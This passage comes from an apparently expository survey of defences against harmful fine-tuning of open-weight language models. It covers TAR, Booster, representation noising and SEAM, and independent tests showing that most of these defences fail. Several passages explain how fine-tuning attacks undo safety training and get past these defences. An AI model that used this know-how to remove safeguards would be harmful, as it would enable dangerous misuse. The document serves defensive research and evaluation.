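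To control curvature, they prove a bound that connects it to the weights. A weight matrix $W$ stretches some inputs more than others, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1(W)$, is the most it can stretch any input. If $H$ is the matrix of the loss's curvatures, then for suitable singular values of $A$ and $C$,

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma(C)\,\cos\phi_1 \cos\phi_2$$

where $A$ and $C$ come from other parts of the network and the cosines measure how well the factors line up. If everything else stays the same, making $\sigma_1(W)$ a thousand times larger makes the guaranteed minimum curvature a thousand times larger too.

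Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), enlarges the biggest singular values in a few layers and adds compensating changes so that the model's outputs stay the same. It needs no training and takes under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point. When the team then trained the model on harmful examples, its harmfulness score ended at 2–4% with the strongest setting, compared with 62–75% for the unaltered model. The score was low because the model's ability to predict text had collapsed, not because it kept refusing harmful requests. The team counts this as a success for the defender. Weaker settings were unreliable, and some made the model learn harmful behavior faster.

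These results come from the safety regime, where the person training the model does not adapt to the defence. For the security regime, Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently knowledgeable adversary can, with manageable effort, restore fast learning despite a broad class of defences, including their own.

They conclude that slowing learning may deter people with little skill or computing power but would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons. It is also a weak deterrent if each step is cheap, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The proof covers only methods that control the speed of learning, so it does not rule out other safeguards, such as a model's lack of the relevant knowledge.

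### Room for legitimate learning

Spectral deformation also fails the fourth premise, because it prevents a model from learning anything, harmful or not. In the safety regime, where it works best, an honest user who wants a model for sorting invoices ends up with a broken one. The method could suit a developer who wants people to run a model but not adapt it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might tie the steep directions to particular kinds of data, so that only harmful learning slows down, but they have not built such a version.

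Open weights exist in large part so that people can adapt them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users increasingly publish adapted versions of existing ones. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restrictions on open models. The case is strongest for countries without the computing power to train a large model, because they can download a small one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions without sending data abroad.

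Selective protection is especially difficult where harmful and useful skills overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which use much the same knowledge. An adversary can also exploit any direction of change that a developer leaves free for honest users. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that safety seemed to depend on, fine-tuning could still mostly undo the safety training by changing other weights. Better security therefore leaves the model less room to learn, which puts the third and fourth premises in tension.

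A brain can adjust the balance between learning and stability from moment to moment. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes how chemical signals such as dopamine and acetylcholine regulate when synapses change and by how much, with effects that vary by brain region. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could likewise protect some customers' models more strictly than others. But a developer who publishes a model's weights has to choose one level of resistance for everyone who downloads them.

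### Keeping control of the learning rule

The simplest way to stop an adversary from controlling the learning rule is to withhold the weights, as providers of hosted fine-tuning do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these providers' controls and monitoring also make a model's flaws harder for outsiders to find. But Gomes notes that Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so a provider also has to use its control of the training to protect safety.

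Casper and colleagues discuss arrangements between hosting and full release. In split deployment, the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two must communicate to produce each token, which is slow, and a user may be able to reconstruct the hidden part from its behaviour. Researchers do not yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. Another arrangement uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than even a small language model has.

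Secure hardware is closer to practical use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains how a hardware enclave works. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into a processor, which encrypts all data leaving it and isolates the protected program from other software on the machine. Before trusting the enclave, a remote party can check that it is genuine and running the expected code. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using such hardware to license models to individual devices, so a customer could run the weights on one machine but not move them to another.

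An enclave could in principle also run an approved training program, with an importance penalty or a store of safety examples inside it. The memory and its learning rule would again be in one physical object, as in a synapse, so an adversary would have to attack the chip. But the obstacles are considerable. Google DeepMind's paper describes training in an enclave as harder than running a finished model there. Gomes reports that most current enclaves run on general-purpose processors, and cites tests in which graphics chips ran DeepSeek models about twelve times faster on average than such processors.

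Gomes would go further and build governance into AI chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a dedicated processor on each chip to verify how its owner uses it. As a first rule, Gomes suggests that chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing. But Gomes also observes that removing safeguards takes negligible computing. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary users would probably miss those runs. Older chips would also keep working without these controls for years, and nobody can lock weights that people have already downloaded.

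These arrangements also give up much of what makes a model open. Casper and colleagues say that split, encrypted and hardware-locked models are not open-weight in the usual sense, and discuss them mainly as stages on the way to a full release, during which a developer can watch for problems. The developer's control ends once the full model is released. Without a full release, outside researchers cannot examine and alter the whole model. They could do both with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let them study the safety of a system near the frontier. A locked model that runs on the user's own device gives up less than a hosted one because private data can stay on the device, but the user still needs the developer's permission to change the model. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche cases.

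### What neuroscience roadmaps propose

Neuroscientists who write about AI safety have mostly focused on problems other than tampering. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate eight ways neuroscience could help, including copying the brain's sensory systems, fine-tuning models on brain recordings and working out the brain's loss functions. None of the eight is about protecting trained behaviour from later fine-tuning. Robustness in their paper means responding safely to unexpected inputs, such as a photograph subtly altered to fool a classifier. Altering an input leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike tampering. They also say that the field needs better theory about when and why imitating the brain makes a system safer.

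Zador and colleagues recommend consolidation and a mixture of fast and slow synapses, but for systems that keep learning after release. In their account, slow synapses resist transient fluctuations, but an adversary's training may not be transient. Their short passage on safety treats continual learning as a problem, because regulators will find it hard to certify a system that keeps changing. The report of the workshop behind their roadmap, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), lists alignment and lifelong learning as separate open questions.

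*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) comes closest to the idea of protected plasticity. It concerns neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, and mentions building safe limits on plasticity into the hardware, an idea it describes as unexplored. These limits would be part of the device that does the learning, so a language model published as a file of weights would not include them.

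## Safeguards trained into the weights before release

An open-weight model's protection has to be in the published weights. This is possible because two models can behave identically and still learn at very different speeds, as the results on spectral deformation showed.

Suppose a model's skill at a harmful task is the product of two weights, $a \times b$. One model has $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, and another has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both have zero skill, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Training either model to raise the skill, with a learning rate of 0.1, adds a tenth of $b$ to $a$ and a tenth of $a$ to $b$ at each step. After one step, the first model's skill is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ and the second's is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The second model needs 37 steps to reach 2.5. Ordinary safety training does not favour the second model, because it measures only present behaviour.

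*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a good defence. Harmful training should take more steps than the adversary can run, the model should keep its other abilities, the protection should extend to harmful data the developer has not seen, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model. The teams that designed the methods below ran most of the tests reported here, and outside researchers have since tested some of the methods more severely.

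### Training under disturbance

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data changes a model's internal activity when it reads its old safety examples. The more harmful the data, the larger the change. Their method disturbs this activity during safety training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Each training step begins by finding the small disturbance that would do the most damage:

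$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}$$

Here $e_l$ is the activity of layer $l$, $L$ is the loss on the safety examples, $\nabla L$ contains the slopes of $L$ with respect to the activity of every layer, and $\rho$ sets the size of the disturbance. The method then adds the disturbance and updates the weights to reduce the loss despite it. This doubles the training time.

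Vaccine's gains were modest. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with up to 20% harmful data. Averaged over the mixtures, the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning was 53.2% with ordinary safety training and 46.4% with Vaccine. The safety training was also weak, since the vaccinated model answered 43.8% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning.

Vaccine is more closely linked to consolidation research than the other methods here. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of safety as a kind of catastrophic forgetting and compare their method with EWC, which a provider would apply during the customer's fine-tuning. EWC held the harmful-response rate at 50.6% however much harmful data the mixture contained, but its accuracy on the film reviews averaged 86.3%, compared with 93.4% for Vaccine. Adding a strong EWC penalty to Vaccine lowered the harmful-response rate on the maths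 task from 69.4% to 42.8%, but also cut maths accuracy from 20.2% to 6.2%.

### Weakening the benefit of a harmful step

Vaccine trains only on safe responses. Its successor, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Booster*, also uses harmful ones, to simulate the first step of an attack. Safety training then minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

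where $w$ stands for the weights, $f$ is the loss on safety examples and $h$ is the loss on harmful ones. The bracket is the amount by which one harmful training step of length $\alpha$ would reduce $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. For a short step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster in effect looks for weights at which the harmful loss is nearly flat. In the two-weight example, it would prefer $b = 0.1$ to $b = 5$.

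Booster reduced harmful responses much more than Vaccine did. When up to 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the average harmful-response rate was 33.6% after ordinary safety training, 28.2% after Vaccine and 10.9% after Booster. Accuracy on the customer's task rose slightly. Safety training took about three times as long, but a developer only has to do it once. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulation, but with only 20, the harmful-response rate was 54%.

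The protection weakened as the customer's dataset grew. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the rate reached 50.9%, compared with 75.3% after ordinary safety training. This is unsurprising because Booster simulates a single fine-tuning step and real fine-tuning takes many. The method also leaves the model's knowledge in place. A Booster model started with a lower loss on harmful text than an ordinary safety-trained model, so it was already better at predicting such text, and further training improved its predictions only slowly.

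Huang and colleagues designed both methods for hosted fine-tuning. The protection would remain in the weights if a developer published them, but these tests do not show how well it would resist an adversary who chose the training method as well as the data.

### Simulating the whole attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate many steps of an attack by an adversary who holds the weights. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then repeats the following cycle:

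1. An inner loop copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an adversary might.
2. An outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become and works out how to change the original weights so that such an attack would achieve less.
3. The same update also corrects the original model for any loss of ordinary ability.

The simulated attacks vary, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one. For removing dangerous knowledge, the team ran 750 of these cycles. The outer loop minimises an objective with two parts:

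$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In the first part, $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights of the copy after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack has succeeded, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the different attacks. The second part concerns the original model before any attack:

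$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is harmless text, $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts it, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activity while processing it. The squared term keeps that activity close to its value in $\theta_0$, the model with only the ordinary safeguard. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping ordinary ability.

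An exact solution would trace how each change in the starting weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR approximates this by finding a change that would make the attacked copy safer and applying it to the original. This assumes the attack would move the weights by the same amount from any starting point.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed making the adversary's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss enormous for the first few steps of an attack, and the adversary then recovered quickly. They therefore trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous subjects, spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This defense eventually held for all 64 steps. For refusals, they used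 a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, using multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons and hacking. Guessing would score 25%, so a score near 25% after an attack means the defense worked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "best rival" is whichever of four other methods had the lowest average score after the attacks.

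| Subject | No defence | Best rival, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, most successful attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 68 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 38 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 36 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

An adversary needs only one attack that works, so the worst cases matter as well as the impressive averages. In biology, six of the 26 attacks raised the score above 50%, and the most successful one brought it almost back to the undefended level. TAR held up better in the other two subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that it resists some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others, and report that a developer can repair particular weaknesses after finding them. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6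 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. On prompts worded to get round refusals, the harmful-response rate averaged 63.9% across five attacks with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The best evidence for TAR is therefore on keeping knowledge out of a model, because its effect on refusal, a safety disposition, was small.

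The claims about TAR's resistance also became more cautious between versions. In the 2024 preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues say that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and they describe tests with 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 conference version lowers the claim to hundreds of steps and describes tests with up to 26 adversaries, which used 500 steps by default. The later figure is the better one to cite.

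### What longer simulations buy

TAR simulates a fresh attack for every outer update, so making the attacks longer soon becomes too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June, describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates an attack of 300 steps and records $\delta$, the total distance and direction that the attack moved the weights. The next 1,000 steps of safety training minimise

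$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$. The model thus learns to refuse both with its present weights and with the attack's displacement added to them. PATCHER then simulates a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. This takes 4,500 attack steps in all. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 safety-training steps would take 4.5 million.

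The paper explains why longer simulations should help with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the direction that safety training takes:

$$\sigma \lesssim \eta\,\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the simulated attack, $T_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the real one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits the ratio of their slopes. The second term vanishes when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, but the first remains, so longer simulations can reduce the error but not remove it. The bound also assumes small steps and a real attack that uses the same harmful data as the simulation.

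The experimental results are consistent with this. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the simulations grew to 300 steps, but beyond that, further computation added less and less protection. The paper suggests that a long simulated attack diverges from the path an attack with different data would take.

With 300 simulated steps, PATCHER reduced the damage from fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful. The model's harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful prompts were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% after ordinary safety training. Simulating a new attack every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 reduced the first rate to 8.8%. The main version took 2.25 hours to train, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

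PATCHER worked less well when the real attack differed from the simulated ones. With one other harmful dataset, the rate on the first set of prompts was 71.4%, barely below the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Changing the adversary's training method pushed the rate above 40% in several tests and above 60% in one. Protection was also weaker on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where the rate was 56.4% with PATCHER and 90.7% without it. The TAR team's published version of Llama-3-8B had a rate of 80.8% in the same test.

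The protection may also hinder honest users, many of whom fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When the testers used LoRA to teach a PATCHER model maths, its accuracy was between 16.6% and 20.0%, compared with 29.6% when they let all the weights change. The problem was worse with Booster. The paper suggests that a model trained to be insensitive to small changes in its weights may also fail to benefit from the limited changes that LoRA makes. This is another example of the stability-plasticity dilemma, here built into the published model.

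### Removing what harmful training would build on

Most of these methods leave dangerous knowledge in the model and make it harder to bring out, although TAR can also start from a safeguard that suppresses the knowledge. Representation noising tries to remove the information that harmful training would build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places it among defences concerned with whether harmful information is recoverable, as opposed to whether the model's present answers are safe. The loss has three parts:

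$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first part, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the loss on harmless text, and keeps the model useful. The last, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign makes those answers less likely. The middle part, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise. An answer cannot contain more information about a request than the internal activity that produced it, so if that activity were pure noise, the later layers could not build a relevant answer. In practice, training brings the activity closer to noise but does not make it pure noise.

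Rosati and colleagues tested the method on the Llama-2-7B chat model, using a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the score from 0.05 to 0.74 without the defence, but only to 0.12 with it. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection (the score was 0.76). When the noise term was removed from the defence, the score was 0.70, so most of the protection depended on that term. The defended model scored within two percentage points of the original on general tests and learned five harmless tasks equally well.

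The protection depended on changing the early layers. When the team applied the defence with the first ten layers held fixed, the score after an attack was about 0.73, as if there had been no defence. Holding the last twelve fixed made almost no difference to the protection. Methods that only make harmful answers less likely mainly change the last layers, which may be why further training undoes them so easily.

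Rosati and colleagues report that their defence worked against types of harm left out of its training, provided that the examples came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset could break it, and so could more intensive fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakened it too. After one harmless task, the harmfulness score produced by the same attack was 0.27 instead of 0.08.

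These failures leave open whether the defence had removed the information. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful text from the model's internal activity. The classifier was less accurate after the defence, and an attack did not restore its accuracy. But recognising that a request is harmful is different from knowing how to fulfil it, so this test cannot show that the dangerous knowledge was missing. Some of it may have been hidden, like the fear memories that mice showed again when experimenters used light to activate the right neurons.

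### Models that damage themselves

Henderson and colleagues' 2023 paper also introduced the idea of a self-destructing model, which is easy to adapt for useful tasks but hard to adapt for harmful ones. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, go further and make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_{\text{use}}$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary data. A small step of harmful training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about

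$$\Delta L_{\text{use}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{use}} = -\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{use}}\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The method, SEAM, trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the cosine negative. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.8, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the ordinary loss by 0.08. A second term in SEAM's loss makes harmful answers less likely, so that an adversary has to take more of these damaging steps. A third trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

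SEAM barely affected Llama-2-7B before an attack. The protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and learned four ordinary tasks about as well. In one experiment, the team built the defence with seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. The strongest attack destroyed the protected model, leaving it with a harmfulness score of 0% and general ability of 26.6%. The unprotected model ended at 77.5% and 48.9%.

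Weak attacks are a harder test for this method because they do less damage. The team counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. In the same experiment, the weakest attack left the protected model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and general ability of 49.7%, so it narrowly succeeded by the team's standard. The unprotected model's harmfulness score was higher, at 27.1%.

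The protection also assumes that the gradients keep opposing each other as the weights change. An adversary could look for a way to train the model on the harmful task without reducing its general ability. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood several adapted attacks, but they leave attacks designed for this purpose and tests on very large models to future research. If SEAM holds up, it would have an important advantage over spectral deformation, which also stops honest users from fine-tuning the model.

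### How close are these methods to metaplasticity?

Booster and TAR are closer to metaplasticity than most of these methods, because both look for weights that keep the model safe now and slow the progress of harmful training later. Spectral deformation, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2026, is closer still, but it cannot protect some weights while others keep changing, as a brain does with its synapses.

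Vaccine and PATCHER let the weights change but train the model so that its refusals survive, much as the mice kept their rotarod skill despite losing many of their old spines. Representation noising is closer to erasing a memory than to protecting one. Self-destructive models resemble Cichon and Gan's experiment, in which learning one task undid another when both used the same dendritic branches. SEAM deliberately creates this kind of interference between harmful learning and everything else the model can do.

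All these similarities are in function only. TAR, Booster and PATCHER draw on adversarial training, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and on meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training. Vaccine also uses a form of adversarial training, and representation noising comes from information theory. SEAM builds on Henderson and colleagues' work in machine learning. Vaccine has an indirect connection to neuroscience through EWC, which its designers used as a rival method but did not build on.

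A published language model also lacks the hidden states that store resistance in the cascade and beaker models. Its weights determine both what it does and how fast it learns, so training that changes its behaviour can also reduce its resistance. In the two-weight example, the resistant model's $b$ starts at 0.1 and grows to about 1.7 by the 37th step of harmful training. Each further step then adds 17 times as much to $a$ as the first step did.

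## Independent stress tests of open-weight safeguards

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to withstand rigorous testing and concluded that progress on tamper resistance is possible. Independent researchers have produced the best evidence on whether TAR and similar defences resist tampering, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and representation noising in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the protected models released by the teams that developed the two methods, used only the kinds of attack each team claimed its safeguard could resist, and checked their evaluation methods with both teams.

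The original tests of representation noising involved no randomness, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues allowed the randomness normal in training and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so the first team had reported its results accurately. But at two of the three training settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

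The same thing happened with TAR. Its designers had reported that two attacks completely failed to restore the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and that a third raised its test score only to about 45% (guessing would give 25%). When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, compared with about 70% for the model before it was protected. Using standard training software and slightly different training settings made the attacks even more reliable, with no noticeable increase in computation.

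Testers could find some of the knowledge without any attack. An early version of the TAR model seemed to be guessing when they looked only at which answer letter it rated most likely. But it got more than 45% right when they asked the same questions in its usual conversational format and read its full replies. A later version passed this check but often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

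Qi and colleagues also ran a wider range of tests on the later version before any attack. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Maths word problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 4.3 | 18.8 |

General knowledge fell about as much as TAR's designers had reported, but that test revealed little of the damage elsewhere. The protected model also answered more harmful requests than the original. Qi and colleagues suggest that training the model to lack dangerous knowledge may have made it forget some of its earlier refusal training, which would mean that one safeguard caused catastrophic forgetting of another.

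Qi and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had really removed information. If a model has lost some knowledge, training on data without that knowledge should not bring it back. Yet for both methods, training on harmless data restored much of the lost performance, so the information had evidently survived in a form that the first tests did not detect. They suspect that TAR's resistance came partly from numerical instability early in the attack, which protects a model much less than removing the knowledge would.

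The original teams' evaluations had two further problems. About three quarters of the questions used to test representation noising also appeared in the data used to train the defence, so it is hard to tell whether the protection would extend to unfamiliar requests. In the TAR preprint, 20 of the 28 simulated adversaries used the same basic approach with different settings. Only two used the kind of fine-tuning that, as TAR's designers reported, largely defeated it, so those failures hardly affected the average.

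### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with TamperBench, covering 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights and nine kinds of tampering, two of which represent well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how willing, specific and convincing the answers are.

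Every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The limit on lost ability mattered because the settings that gave Qwen3-8B its highest harmfulness score also cut its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other teams had released with defences already in place. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Roughly 0.08 of the difference came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because better answers receive higher harmfulness scores, the TAR model's lower score may be partly due to reduced capability rather than resistance to tampering.

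One defence, called CRL, did help against accidental loss of safety training. It disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of how well CRL works.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings each defence's designers recommended. Booster and three other methods left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The other two defences cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from 0.38–0.46 to less than 0.1, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still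 at least 0.70.

The recommended settings might not suit a new model, and some designers had planned for weaker adversaries. To give the defences a fairer chance, the team tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weakened attack, then searched again for that attack's most effective settings on each tuned model. Under the weakened attack, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the safety-trained Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, however, no tuned defence brought harmfulness below 0.82.

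Larger models were no harder to tamper with in preliminary tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight models from the same families. After a different attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the smaller Qwen model scored 0.89. The larger Llama's higher score may partly reflect better answers. The team did not test any defences on the larger models.

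TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing, so its results do not apply to models that lack dangerous knowledge. It also uses the same attacks on every model. A determined adversary would design an attack to defeat a particular defence, so the scores may understate how vulnerable the defended models are.

### Resistance that wears off

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), from another group, tested six defences against continued attacks on four models. Harmfulness rose in all 72 training runs as training went on. In the harshest runs on Llama-3.1, every defended model's harmfulness ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The paper concludes that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning instead of preventing it. Cascade synapses under steady pressure likewise mostly delay the overwriting of a memory.

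Defences can delay harmful fine-tuning only briefly. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against a different kind of tampering, included a brief test of harmful fine-tuning on a small Llama model. Every defence, including Booster, scored within 0.07 of the undefended model by the end. The paper left harmful fine-tuning out of its main evaluation because the defences' results were too similar to distinguish. That is reasonable for a study of another threat, but an attacker who has the weights can choose whichever attack works, including harmful fine-tuning.

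A comparison of models only before and after an attack misses any delay. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead measured models at regular intervals during harmful fine-tuning and combined the results in one score:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{ability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for "tamper resistance integral", and $T$ is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the TRI multiplies the two at each moment, a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. Suppose safety is 0.9 and ability is 0.1 for the first half of an attack, and the values then swap. Their product is 0.09 throughout, so the TRI is 0.09, whereas multiplying their averages of 0.5 would give 0.25.

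TAR came last among eleven models, with a TRI of 0.145 in the ranking (the discussion gives 0.161). Its average safety was 0.917, but its average ability was 0.144. The safety score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guessed on these four-choice questions would get 25% right and score 0.75. The TAR model got only about 8% right, presumably because it often gave no usable answer.

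The highest-ranked defended model used latent adversarial training, which, like Vaccine, disturbs a model's internal activity during training. It scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly newer Llama release scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. An undefended Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, came first with 0.358.

Defences such as SEAM are meant to ruin a model during harmful training, so a loss of ability under attack is a success for the defender, but it lowers the TRI score. It would be more informative to report separately how useful the model is before an attack, how useful it is after harmless fine-tuning, and how much dangerous ability an adversary can recover.

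### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Casper and colleagues compared designers' claims about their defences with the results of outside tests. Designers often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In outside tests, ordinary safety training and methods for removing knowledge failed within dozens of training steps, and the strongest confirmed resistance lasted only several hundred steps. Models protected by longer-lasting methods tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

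The gap is real but somewhat smaller than it looks, because a training step usually processes several examples at once. Three hundred steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. But the TAR preprint claimed resistance to thousands of steps, so that comparison is direct and the shortfall is large.

### What a fair test needs

A claim that a model resists tampering means little without a stated limit on the adversary's resources. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary ratings for safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that nobody can open the safe, but a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is enough. A similar rating for a model would have to specify the adversary's computing power, data and expertise, and the kinds of tampering allowed. The number of fine-tuning steps alone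 is a poor measure because steps vary in size and in how much computing they require.

The tester also has to measure the model's abilities before and after the attack. A defence may have worked if the model loses its abilities only during harmful training, but one that makes the model nearly useless from the start harms honest users even if nobody attacks. Tests should cover several skills, since TAR's loss of general knowledge looked tolerable while its maths ability had collapsed.

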